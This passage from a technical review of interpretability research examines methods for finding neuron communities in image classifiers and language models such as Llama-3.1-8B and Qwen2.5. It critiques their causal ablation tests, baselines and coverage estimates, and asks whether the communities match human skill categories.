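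This improved the grouping, but the descriptions still overlapped. One task used pixels near the centre to recognise the cross and the ribbon, and another used central pixels to recognise five different shapes. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledged that they still could not tell which input values lead to which outputs and had no rule for choosing the number of tasks.

This approach can also give inputs too much weight when they far outnumber outputs. For the diagrams, the description of each neuron's role has 400 entries for inputs and 10 for outputs. The researchers scaled both kinds of entry to between 0 and 1 but did not correct for the number of each. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, over 99% of the entries would describe inputs. Unless most of those entries are tiny, neurons will be grouped almost entirely by the inputs that drive them. Lange and colleagues found in their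 digit classifiers that such groups can differ greatly from groups based on how neurons affect the output.

### InnerSightNet

Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, applied a descendant of the April 2018 method to real photographs. They call it InnerSightNet. It works in three steps:

1. Treat each neuron of an ordinary layer, or each channel of a convolutional one, as a node. For channels, compute the edge weights from their outputs on the data instead of from the filters.
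2. Sort each layer into communities with expectation-maximisation, using separate tables for positive and negative connections, as in April 2018. Repeat this for every number of communities from 1 to 20, with 100 random starts.
3. Keep the number of communities with the best score. The score rewards communities whose members are sensitive to the same inputs, produce consistent outputs and share connections.

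The last step addresses a weakness of the earlier methods, which required users to choose the number of communities. As printed, the formula for edge weights between channels gives a larger weight to two channels whose outputs differ more, which seems backwards.

Lan and colleagues blanked out patches of 5 × 5 pixels to find out which parts of a picture a community uses. They chose patches over single pixels because neighbouring pixels are correlated. This is sensible, but a 5 × 5 patch covers 3% of an MNIST picture and only 0.05% of a 224 × 224 photograph. They also set the blanked pixels to zero, which is the background value in MNIST. Blanking therefore leaves empty space unchanged, so it cannot reveal a community that responds to empty space.

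The MNIST network took full 28 × 28 pixel images and had layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, which InnerSightNet divided into 14, 15 and 10 communities. Switching off one community in the first layer lowered accuracy on the digit 3 by 33 percentage points, and on 1 and 2 by five to six points. Switching off another, in the second layer, lowered accuracy on 0 by 16 points. These effects are large and fairly specific, but the explanations offered for them, such as "curves and angles", are guesses based on which digits were affected and on the blanking maps.

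For photographs, Lan and colleagues used a network that tells cats from dogs, trained on about 9,900 pictures and tested on 1,000. Its three convolutional layers have 32, 64 and 128 channels, which fell into only 3, 3 and 4 communities respectively. The communities did separate useful channels from less useful ones. In the first layer, switching off a community of 26 channels lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 98.5%, while switching off a community of three lowered it to 97.9%. After they switched off the least useful community in every layer, 70 of the 224 channels remained and the network still classified 93.6% of the pictures correctly.

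Other claims have little evidence behind them. When they switched off one community in the third layer, accuracy rose from 98.7% to 98.8%, a difference of one picture out of 1,000. They concluded from this that the community contained noise. They also compared InnerSightNet with three other ways of grouping neurons, including Filan's and Hod's, and its advantage in finding noise on the same photographs was at most about two pictures. They report no comparison with random groups of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage from switching off a community comes from the way the neurons were grouped.

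Photographs gave fewer communities than digits, which Lan and colleagues point out is odd. They suggest that the task matters more than the data, since telling two animals apart takes fewer kinds of useful neuron than telling ten digits apart. If so, higher-dimensional data need not produce a more complicated explanation. But the two networks also differ in architecture and in how the edges were computed, so a fair test would keep the photographs and vary the number of classes.

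InnerSightNet took about four hours on the digit network and seven on the photograph network. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the many repetitions of expectation-maximisation, but for networks this size the repetitions total a few trillion operations, which an ordinary processor can do in under a minute. Much of the time may instead go into overheads or into computing the score, which uses the sensitivity of every neuron to every input value and so would take longer with higher-dimensional data.

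### Describing a community by its texts

Role vectors are even less suitable for language models. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Giving every possible token at every position its own input value would turn a 200-token text into nearly 26 million dimensions. It is also unclear what the average of a word would be.

Shilov and colleagues describe a community by the texts on which it passes their tests for necessity and sufficiency, and by how the model's prediction changes without it. These descriptions don't use input dimensions, so the amount of computation depends on the number of texts instead of the number of possible input values.

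This can give very clear descriptions. The community that promotes words beginning with a vowel passed the tests on 20,339 texts, and 99.7% of those end in the article "an". Comparing predictions also shows what a community does, which the diagram experiment did not. After "Last updated date: 22", the model predicts "nd" with near certainty, but without one community of 21 neurons it predicts "th" with probability 0.99, so this community helps choose the right ending for the number.

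Correlation remains a problem, but now it is between features of the texts. If a community passes only on texts that share both a topic and a phrase, the list of those texts alone can't show whether the topic or the phrase matters. Researchers have to define the behaviour first and then collect varied texts that fit it, as Shilov and colleagues did with their 8,000 texts ending in "an". They say many other behaviours have unclear boundaries and need manual inspection, which is hard to do for thousands of communities.

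The bigger cost is that the communities depend on which texts the researchers sample. Two neurons of average frequency need to be important together on at least 11 of the ten million texts to get an edge. A mechanism that the model uses once in a million texts would usually be missed, however cleanly a few neurons implement it. Shilov and colleagues accordingly added texts for behaviours that they expected to involve few neurons:

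| Added texts | Number kept |
|---|---|
| Computer code in 16 languages | 246,000 |
| French, German, Spanish and Russian grammar | 99,000 |
| Quiz questions | 50,000 |
| Famous passages the model has memorised | 46,000 |
| Switches from one language to another | 29,000 |

These make up less than 5% of the collection, but they mean human expectations about what a model does had some influence on the search.

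The particular texts drawn from a given mixture seem to matter little. The communities explained 10.2% of the texts used to find them and 10.3% of new texts from the same sources. A similar experiment with a tenth as many texts reached 9.9%, though on a somewhat different test set.

Neither comparison changes the mixture, and Shilov and colleagues don't measure how much the communities depend on it. None of their sources consists of conversations with an assistant, for example, so explaining a chatbot would probably require a new graph built from conversations. They also warn that failing to find a community for some behaviour doesn't show that the model lacks one, since the collection may contain too few relevant texts.

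## Do communities in language models match human categories of skill?

The communities that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B perform narrow tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a number. People usually describe a model's abilities more broadly, as reasoning, translation or empathy. If a model's parts divided along those lines, a few dozen labels would explain a lot about it. One study started from a list of human skills and found that its communities matched human categories about as well as chance. Another derived its groups from the data and got recognisable topics, but did not test whether the groups do anything.

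### From skills to blocks of weights

Bhandari, Chen and Gao, in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used whole weight matrices as nodes. Each layer of a Llama model has seven of these blocks, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part, so a model with 32 layers has 224. The researchers linked them to skills in three steps:

1. They listed 53 skills from cognitive science in four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They then took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT 3.5 choose the skills that each question needs, for up to 100 questions per set. The link between a skill and a data set is the number of questions that need the skill.
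2. They pruned the model separately for each data set, deleting the weights that seemed to matter least for its questions. The link between a data set and a block is (1 − |Δ|) · r, where Δ is the change in accuracy after pruning and r is the share of the block's weights that survived.
3. To link a skill to a block, they multiplied the two links for each data set and added up the results.

They then removed the skills and data sets from the network and connected the blocks directly. The edge between blocks a and b has the weight

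P(a, b) = Σₛ B(s, a) · B(s, b)

where B(s, a) is the link between skill s and block a. Two blocks get a strong edge if they both have strong links to the same skills.

Suppose there are two data sets, algebra and stories. Reasoning is needed for 90 algebra questions and 40 story questions, and empathy for 60 story questions only. Pruning lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on both sets. Three blocks might then look like this:

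| Block | Weights kept for algebra | Weights kept for stories | Link to reasoning | Link to empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 60% | 86.4 | 32.4 |
| Y | 60% | 80% | 77.4 | 43.2 |
| Z | 80% | 80% | 93.6 | 43.2 |

For example, X has a link of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to algebra and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to stories. Its link to reasoning is therefore 90 × 0.72 + 40 × 0.54 = 86.4. The edge between X and Y has a weight of about 8,090, and the edge between X and Z has a weight of about 9,490.

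X and Y matter for opposite data sets, yet their edge is only 15% weaker than the edge between X and Z. One reason is that Z keeps many weights for every data set, which strengthens all its edges. Louvain largely corrects for this, because modularity accounts for each node's total edge weight. The other reason is that both data sets need reasoning, which blurs the difference between the blocks in a way no algorithm can later undo. The real network probably has the same problem, since many of the 174 data sets need skills like reasoning and problem-solving. That network was also so dense that the researchers thinned it out.

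They used Louvain to divide the network of blocks into communities, combining the results of 100 runs, and analyzed a network of skills in a similar way, linking two skills if they rely on the same blocks. They studied three models with about seven billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, another chat model based on Llama. These models are closely related, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

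### The match with human categories

The models' skill communities did not match the four categories cognitive scientists use, which group empathy with theory of mind and reading with writing. The adjusted Rand index between the communities and the categories ranged from −0.05 to 0.08, which is close to chance agreement. A second measure that also corrects for chance ranged from −0.05 to 0.10. The match was equally poor for all three models, for two pruning methods, and however many weights the researchers deleted.

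The communities of blocks had different mixes of skills, with p-values below 0.05. But this is weak evidence of specialisation, because the network was built to connect blocks with similar skill profiles. Dividing it tends to produce communities with different profiles even if the skill labels mean little.

The communities are also heavily interlinked. Bhandari and colleagues measured this with the participation coefficient,

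1 − Σ (share of the block's links that go to community c)²

which is 0 if all of a block's links go to one community and approaches 1 if they spread evenly over many. Most blocks scored between 0.6 and 1. A block with a score of 0.6 can have at most 63% of its links in any single community.

The skill labels may explain the poor match. They include echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound) and relationship management, which multiple-choice questions in text seem unlikely to test. ChatGPT 3.5 may also have chosen skills inconsistently. Pruning did detect real differences between data sets, since the patterns of deleted weights formed clusters that differed clearly from each other and from random pruning (p < 0.001). So the blocks that matter do depend on the task, but these 53 skills may describe the tasks poorly.

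Bhandari and colleagues compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, whose specialised regions rely heavily on each other. The comparison may be right, but the match between communities and skills would also be near chance if the two were unrelated.

### Fine-tuning the matched blocks

A map of skills should help someone who wants to improve one of them. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by matching each community to data sets with a similar mix of skills, then fine-tuning the model on those data sets, which means training it further. They compared four conditions:

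- training only the blocks in the matched community
- training the same number of random blocks from outside it
- training all the blocks
- no further training

Training all the blocks gave the highest accuracy for every model. Training the matched community was not significantly better than training random blocks, although it changed the weights more. The map therefore failed its only practical test, and the researchers advise against using skills to choose which blocks to fine-tune.

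The blocks could still have specialised roles. The random blocks were of the same type as the ones they replaced and only one or two layers away, so the comparison would miss a skill spread over neighbouring layers. The researchers also held out only 100 questions for validation, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which could hide a small advantage on any one data set. And fine-tuning shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already has it. Ablating the matched blocks and checking which skills get worse would have been a more direct test.

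### Grouping neurons and texts together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort neurons and texts at the same time, pairing each community of neurons with the texts on which it is most active. They do not start from a list of skills. They argue that nobody knows in advance which functions a model separates, so choosing texts for each function and looking for the matching neurons could miss the real divisions.

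It doesn't use a graph. The input is a table with one row per feed-forward neuron and one column per text. Each entry is the neuron's average activation on the text, ignoring sign, in standard deviations above or below the neuron's own average. The method looks for the division F into K communities with the highest value of

L(F) = ξ(F) · B(F)

The first factor, ξ, is the average entry over all pairs of a neuron and a text that belong together. Yu and colleagues call it activation modularity, but it isn't Newman and Girvan's modularity, since there are no edges to count. The second factor is

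B(F) = K / Σ 1/(nₖ · mₖ)

where community k has nₖ neurons and mₖ texts. This is the harmonic mean of the number of pairs in each community, and it falls sharply if any community is tiny. With four neurons and four texts, two communities of two neurons and two texts each give B = 4. If one community has a single neuron and a single text and the other has the rest, B is only 1.8.

The algorithm, IterD, starts from a rough division. It moves each neuron in turn to the community that raises L the most, then does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

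The researchers studied three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The largest has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons. They used 8,400 instructions, with 1,200 in each of seven categories: coding, maths, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 to find the communities and kept the other 1,400 for testing.

### What the scores mean

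The table gives results for the 7-billion-weight model, with L and ξ for ten communities. To get the accuracy figures, Yu and colleagues described each text only by how active it made each community, then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict which of the seven categories the text came from.

| Method | L (millions) | ξ | Accuracy, 10 communities | Accuracy, 20 communities |
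|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 13.1 | 0.639 | 70.7% | 79.3% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 12.5 | 0.624 | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 9.8 | 0.518 | 73.0% | 78.9% |
| Spectral clustering | 1.3 | 0.384 | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 16.9 | 0.522 | 64.9% | 77.8% |
| IterD | 25.2 | 0.702 | 75.4% | 81.8% |

IterD has a much higher L than the other methods, but it is the only one designed to maximise L. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and there IterD leads the next best method by about two percentage points. With 1,400 test texts, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about one point. IterD came first in all 24 comparisons, across three models, four numbers of communities and two classifiers, so its advantage is probably real but small. L is a poor guide to accuracy, since spectral co-clustering has the second-highest L and the second-lowest accuracy with ten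 communities.

Random guessing would be right 14% of the time, so ten numbers per text carry a lot of information about its category. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses. Yu and colleagues also didn't test random groups of neurons as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on the grouping.

The factor B has a large influence on the communities. It is highest when every community has the same number of pairs. For the largest model with ten communities, that maximum is about 37.1 million, and IterD reached 35.9 million, or 97% of it. The communities are therefore almost equal in size by this measure, averaging 53,000 neurons, but there is no reason to think a model uses as much space for ethics as for coding. A community of six neurons, like the one that promotes words beginning with a vowel, could never score well.

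The results also do not show that the model's functions are "decoupled", because the method requires every neuron to belong to exactly one community. Yu and colleagues note that earlier work found considerable overlap between the neurons active for different functions. They present the restriction as a simplification and suggest looking for each neuron's other roles afterwards.

### Comparing the two studies

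Both studies use units or groups that are too big to explain individual predictions. A weight block in Llama 2 7B contains between 17 and 45 million weights, which belong to thousands of neurons or several attention heads. The method averages the neurons in a block together before it looks for communities, even if they do different jobs. Yu and colleagues start from single neurons but then divide them into at most 20 communities.

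Bhandari and colleagues chose their skills in advance, and the skill labels determine which blocks get strong edges. Yu and colleagues used their seven categories only for testing, but they kept only texts that clearly belonged to one category and took equal numbers from each, which makes clean divisions between the categories more likely. Real requests often mix categories, for instance by asking for code to be explained in French.

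Only Bhandari and colleagues intervened on a model to test their communities, and the result was negative. Yu and colleagues' evidence is only correlational. They assume that strongly active neurons matter for the text, but activation alone seemed a poor guide to which neurons matter in Shilov and colleagues' causal tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating a "maths" community in Qwen and checking whether performance drops more on maths than on translation would be a direct test.

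### Groups that matter when switched off

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, did run ablations. They analyzed activity in the models with independent component analysis, which neuroscientists use to find brain regions that are active together. The method treats the recorded activity as a mixture of independent signals and estimates how strongly each unit takes part in each signal. The units were the numbers that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, 9,216 in total for GPT-2.

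Switching off ten of the resulting groups, less than 2% of the units, lowered GPT-2's accuracy at sorting news stories from 86.1% to 55.6%. Switching off 15% of the units at random lowered it only to 84.9%. So the groups contain important units, but they don't seem to correspond to particular skills. Switching off groups in the same way in Qwen2.5-3B reduced scores on all seven tasks to below 2%, and the model mostly stopped producing usable answers. A few units that every task depends on would explain this just as well as functional groups would.

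Similar groups also reappeared less often in larger models. The researchers extracted ten reference groups from one set of texts and counted how often similar groups appeared in other texts. Adding up their counts over four kinds of text gives 2,716 matches for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 for ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten groups per text are too few. That may be right, but they didn't test it, and less stable groups would produce the same counts.

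In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for a link between groups and broad abilities. They sorted sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups by the texts that activate them, and linked the groups to 45 capabilities. Suppressing groups linked to a capability reduced the probability of the correct answer significantly more than suppressing unrelated groups (p < 0.01). However, they had also used the effects of interventions to decide which groups to link, so some of this difference may result from how they chose the groups.

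### Whose categories?

A deeper objection is that human skill categories may be the wrong ones for a language model. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines form different concepts, and warn that researchers are biased towards finding human-like ones. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest giving such concepts new names, as a reminder that the model's version probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked out.

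The best example from Hewitt and colleagues comes from chess. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four top grandmasters, who had not known them before. Language models are a less clear case because they learn from human writing, which already reflects human categories. Hewitt and colleagues consider the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow, but argue that it should widen again once machines surpass people.

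Bhandari and colleagues' results fit the objection, since the four human categories didn't match the model's communities. They suggest refining the list of categories to capture more of human cognition, but that wouldn't help if the model's categories aren't human ones.

Yu and colleagues partly answer the objection by not fixing the categories beforehand. But they had another language model name the communities from the texts that activate them most, and it was bound to use familiar words. They conclude that all the communities correspond to functions "tightly aligned with human knowledge or skill". In an example with five communities, though, the descriptions were:

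- instructions that give the model a task or a persona
- short, direct queries
- content in languages other than English
- creative writing
- competitive programming problems

The last two are skills in the ordinary sense, but the second is about the length and form of a request, and the third its language. These communities seem to match the kinds of text the model receives at least as much as the abilities it needs to respond.

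Sun and colleagues address the objection most directly. They took their 45 capabilities from 5,683 papers about language models instead of from psychology, and they stress that people and models may do the same named task through different computations. A person who answers a question about an earlier paragraph has to remember it, whereas a language model may still have the paragraph in its input and only need to look it up. A test of "memory" would then measure different things in people and models. On their account, a capability is only a name for whatever a model does on a certain set of tasks. This definition is defensible, but it loses most of the appeal of human categories, because readers can no longer infer how a model does a task from how people do it.

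## How much of a language model's behaviour do neuron communities explain?

Communities of tens of thousands of neurons are too coarse to explain why a model predicted one word rather than another. Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for communities of at most 128 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on individual predictions. These communities partly explain about one prediction in ten, though that figure depends heavily on what counts as an explanation.

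### Measuring how far a prediction moves

A language model's prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token that could come next. KL divergence compares the intact model's list, p, with the list after an ablation, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

The sum runs over all tokens w, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula averages the logarithm of p/q, weighting each token by its probability under the intact model. Therefore, e to the power of the KL divergence is the typical factor by which the tokens likely under the intact model have lost probability. A divergence of 0.2 corresponds to a factor of 1.2, 0.7 to a factor of 2, and 4.99 to a factor of about 150.

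### Three causal tests

The tests ask whether a community C explains what a set of layers S contributes to the prediction on one text. Each test sets some neurons in S to zero at the last position of the text:

1. Community necessity: zero the community's neurons in S. The prediction must change, with KL(p ‖ p without C) ≥ 0.7.
2. Layer necessity: zero all the feed-forward neurons in S. Again the prediction must change, with KL(p ‖ p without S) ≥ 0.7.
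3. Sufficiency: zero all the feed-forward neurons in S except the community's. The prediction must stay nearly the same, with KL(p ‖ p with only C in S) ≤ 0.2.

The last two tests also spare the "always-on" neurons, the 17 that are important on more than a fifth of all texts.

Suppose only two words can follow a text, "essential" with probability 0.9 and "crucial" with probability 0.1. A community might give these results:

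| Neurons set to zero in S | Probability of "essential" | KL divergence | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community | 0.2 | 1.15 | at least 0.7 |
| All except always-on | 0.3 | 0.79 | at least 0.7 |
| All except always-on and the community | 0.8 | 0.04 | at most 0.2 |

This community passes all three tests, so it explains the contribution of S on this text.

Each test would be too easy to pass on its own. A community containing every neuron in an important layer would pass the first. Even an empty community would pass the third if the layers in S contributed nothing to the prediction, which is why those layers are required to contribute to it.

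Shilov and colleagues set neurons to zero instead of to their average output. Zeroing whole layers can put a model in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage in the layer test may come from this disruption. The disruption makes the sufficiency result more impressive, because the prediction has to hold despite it. The cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.2 are also choices, and stricter ones would lower the number of explained texts.

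### Six neurons and the word "an"

The community that promotes words beginning with a vowel has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These six layers contain 86,016 feed-forward neurons, four of them always-on. On 8,000 texts ending in the article "an", the three tests gave these results:

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
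|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The intact model gives its top word an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large.

Zeroing six neurons does more damage than zeroing 86,012. One possible reason is that the other neurons in these layers promote plausible words regardless of their first letter. With only the six zeroed, those neurons would still promote words that start with consonants, and nothing would counteract them. Shilov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

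The researchers chose the 8,000 texts without regard to whether the community worked on them, so the results show that it works on most texts ending in "an". A minority of predictions barely changed without the six neurons, including those in common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model apparently has other ways to predict the word.

The comparison with six random neurons is a weak control. Most neurons hardly matter on any given text, so disabling almost any six influential neurons would do more damage than disabling six random ones. A stronger control would use six neurons that score equally high on the same texts but belong to other communities.

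### Which of the six neurons are necessary?

Six neurons have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, few enough to try them all. Shilov and colleagues took 100 texts on which the community passes, zeroed everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons, and measured the prediction with each subset kept. Because each neuron is in a different layer, the layer number identifies it:

| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
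|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest, since it restores most of the prediction on its own. Yet removing it from the full community changes almost nothing, because the other neurons compensate. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

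The community is therefore necessary even though no single neuron in it is, and a researcher who ablated the six neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters. The attribution score could have the same problem because it estimates the effect of removing one neuron. The method probably still finds these six because it keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer, however low their scores, and the six are in different layers, so they don't displace one another.

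The subsets also show that a community can be larger than its behaviour requires. The neurons in layers 14 and 5 alone preserve the prediction about as well as all six. Removing only those two leaves some of the behaviour intact, with a divergence of 0.65, and also removing a third neuron, in layer 12, raises the divergence to 2.20. None of the three tests requires a community to be as small as possible, so some members of larger communities may contribute little.

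### A copying community with one critical neuron

Other communities are much less redundant. One community of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. When a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe" ends with "should check the", the intact model predicts "Delta" with near certainty. Without the seven neurons, it predicts "location" with probability 0.85.

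Removing a single neuron in layer 23 from this community raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is clearly necessary, at least when the rest of the tested layers are off. Someone trying to stop the model from copying such names could start with that one neuron, but interfering with "an" would require finding several.

It remains unclear how the copying works. Only attention can move the name from its earlier position to the end of the text, so the seven neurons presumably act on attention's output. Induction heads, which continue repeated passages, are an obvious candidate for moving the name, but Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the community works with them.

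Some communities perform calculations. After "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x", the model correctly predicts 47, but ablating a community of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 changes its prediction to 43. Similarly, in a sentence about 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, ablating an eight-neuron addition community makes the model give the remainder as four instead of three. Both wrong answers are about the right size, so the communities seem to help more with finding the exact number than with recognising roughly what belongs there.

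### How many predictions pass

To measure coverage, Shilov and colleagues ran the tests on 8.9 million texts that they had not used to find the communities. A text counts as explained if at least one community passes all three tests on at least one layer. They also tried stricter requirements:

| Requirement for a single community | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| At least 4 layers | 8.7% |
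| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| At most 16 neurons and at least 1 layer | 6.7% |
| At most 16 neurons and at least 8 layers | 2.5% |

The first figure corresponds to about 910,000 texts. Of these, 84% also meet the four-layer requirement, so most of the coverage doesn't depend on the lenient rule that one layer is enough. About two thirds of the covered texts have an explanation of at most 16 neurons, out of the 430,080 in the layers the method searched.

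A few communities account for a disproportionate share of the texts covered. At one level of detail, ten communities cover about 1.5% of all texts, but it takes thousands to cover 10.3%. This is partly because some grammatical choices come up constantly, whereas a community for one fixed phrase is useful only when that phrase appears.

### How much could wrong groups explain?

A text can have hundreds of candidate communities, each tested on many sets of layers, and only one test has to pass. Some tests would pass even if the neurons were grouped wrongly. To find out how many, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities within each layer. Each shuffled community kept its size and layers, and each neuron appeared as often as before.

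This comparison comes from a smaller experiment, which built graphs from a million texts and measured coverage on 852,263 others. The real communities covered 9.94% of these texts, more than three times the 2.91% covered by the shuffled communities.

The shuffled figure probably includes some genuine effects. Suppose two communities each have one neuron in layer 5, and the shuffle swaps them. A test restricted to layer 5 still zeroes or keeps one of these neurons at a time, so any text that one of them explained by itself remains explained. Such texts are evidence that single neurons matter, but only the additional seven percentage points are evidence that the algorithm grouped neurons correctly.

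Shuffling should hurt more when a community has to pass on several layers together, because passing then depends on the right neurons being grouped together. A shuffled baseline would therefore be more informative for the four-layer or twelve-layer requirement, but Shilov and colleagues report one only for the one-layer requirement.

The same experiment compared eight ways of choosing the important neurons for the graph:

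| Score for each neuron | Texts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the word that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled communities (for comparison) | 2.91% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
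| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

The choice of gradient makes little difference, but scores that use no gradient do much worse. This is partly to be expected, because activation alone does not show whether later layers use a neuron's output, and the tests depend on that.

### What "explained" leaves out

When a community explains a text, it accounts for the contribution of only some layers, while the rest of the model runs normally. Each layer contains about 3% of the model's feed-forward neurons. Even for the 3.3% of texts that meet the twelve-layer requirement, up to 20 of the 32 feed-forward layers may be running normally.

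Based on the coverage figures, the best single community explains roughly 0.6 to 1.6 of the 32 feed-forward layers, averaged over all texts, including the unexplained ones. The lower number assumes that texts barely meet each requirement, and the higher number assumes that they exceed it by as much as the figures allow. The total could be higher if several communities explain different layers of the same text, but the tests cover one community at a time.

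The explanations leave out attention. It runs normally in every test, so they never include how information moved from one word to another. Neurons at earlier positions also stay on, so the explanations omit what those neurons computed about the preceding words, which is nearly all of the processing for most texts. The search skipped the last two layers, and the always-on neurons are not themselves explained.

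In the "an" example, the ablation turned "essential" into "crucial" in the sentence about diagnostic services, which barely changed the meaning. The six neurons explain why the word starts with a vowel, but not how the model came to describe the role of diagnostic services as important, which is the more interesting part of the prediction.

Some communities change the model's probabilities without changing its top prediction. For example, a pair of neurons in layer 29 suppresses the word "fraction" and its plural. After "we could conceivably give", the model predicts "fractions" with probability 0.21 normally and 0.74 without the pair. This counts as a large effect because the probabilities change a lot, but "fractions" is the top prediction in both cases.

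### Why are most texts unexplained?

The remaining 90% may involve behaviour that doesn't depend on any small group of neurons, or behaviour that depends on small groups the method failed to find. The evidence supports both explanations.

Factual knowledge seems to be spread across many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. It also reports that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a mechanism can be understandable even when it involves many neurons. A limit of 128 neurons could exclude such a mechanism.

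*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs at once. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. This seems to be strong evidence that few neurons matter.

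The number of neurons left is still large, though. In a forum post that was not peer reviewed, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep. OLMo 7B needed about 105,000 per token and Granite 8B about 170,000. Both models are close to Llama-3.1-8B in size, and both counts are around a thousand times the 128-neuron limit.

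The unexplained texts may not need as many neurons as these numbers suggest. Both studies removed neurons from all layers at once, whereas the community tests leave most of the model running. Both also kept the most strongly activated neurons, but activation was a poor guide to importance in Llama, so a better ranking might preserve the predictions with far fewer neurons.

The method probably also misses communities. It keeps five neurons per layer for each text, so a mechanism with dozens of neurons in one layer can never appear whole on one text, and the method has to assemble it from fragments. Addition may be an example. The addition community that Shilov and colleagues highlight has eight neurons across two layers, so it can include at most seven of the 28 known addition neurons in layer 18. The others may be redundant, or the algorithm may have assigned them to other communities.

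The method can also miss mechanisms that share neurons or span several positions in a text. More texts of the same kind wouldn't remove these limitations, and increasing the number of texts from one million to ten million seems to have raised coverage only slightly.

Shilov and colleagues suggest why some behaviours might use few neurons and others many. Reserving neurons for one job uses up capacity, which may be worthwhile only for frequent tasks that need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket. Concentrating these tasks in a few neurons might also reduce interference with other tasks. This explanation is plausible, but frequent behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find, so the list of discovered communities would look much the same even if rare behaviours used equally small groups.

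A text can also fail, regardless of the number of neurons, because several layers can each do the same job. Removing one set of layers then changes little, so the text fails the layer test. Removing more layers might make the text pass that test, but it might also remove too much for any small community to preserve the prediction. Shilov and colleagues don't report how many of the unexplained texts failed each test, so it is unclear how common this is.

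### An experiment that would tell

Researchers could separate these explanations by looking for a small set of neurons on each unexplained text directly, without a graph:

1. Draw 10,000 unexplained texts at random.
2. For each text, zero single layers and larger sets of layers, and keep the sets that pass the layer test. Count the texts with no such set separately.
3. Rank the neurons in each remaining set of layers by their attribution scores on that text. Keep the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the always-on neurons, until the divergence falls to 0.2 or less.
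4. Check that zeroing the selected neurons raises the divergence to at least 0.7.
5. Compare the selected neurons across texts to see whether the same groups recur.

If explaining the model's behaviour on most texts took thousands of neurons, the behaviour would probably be spread out, and a better community detection algorithm wouldn't help. If a few dozen neurons were usually enough and the same ones kept recurring, the current method would be missing real communities.

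A third possible result is that a few dozen neurons are enough to explain the model's prediction on each text, but the neurons differ from text to text. There would then be no reusable communities to find. This is realistic because Shilov and colleagues note that earlier work could often reduce a single prediction to a small group of neurons, but didn't show that the same groups recur.

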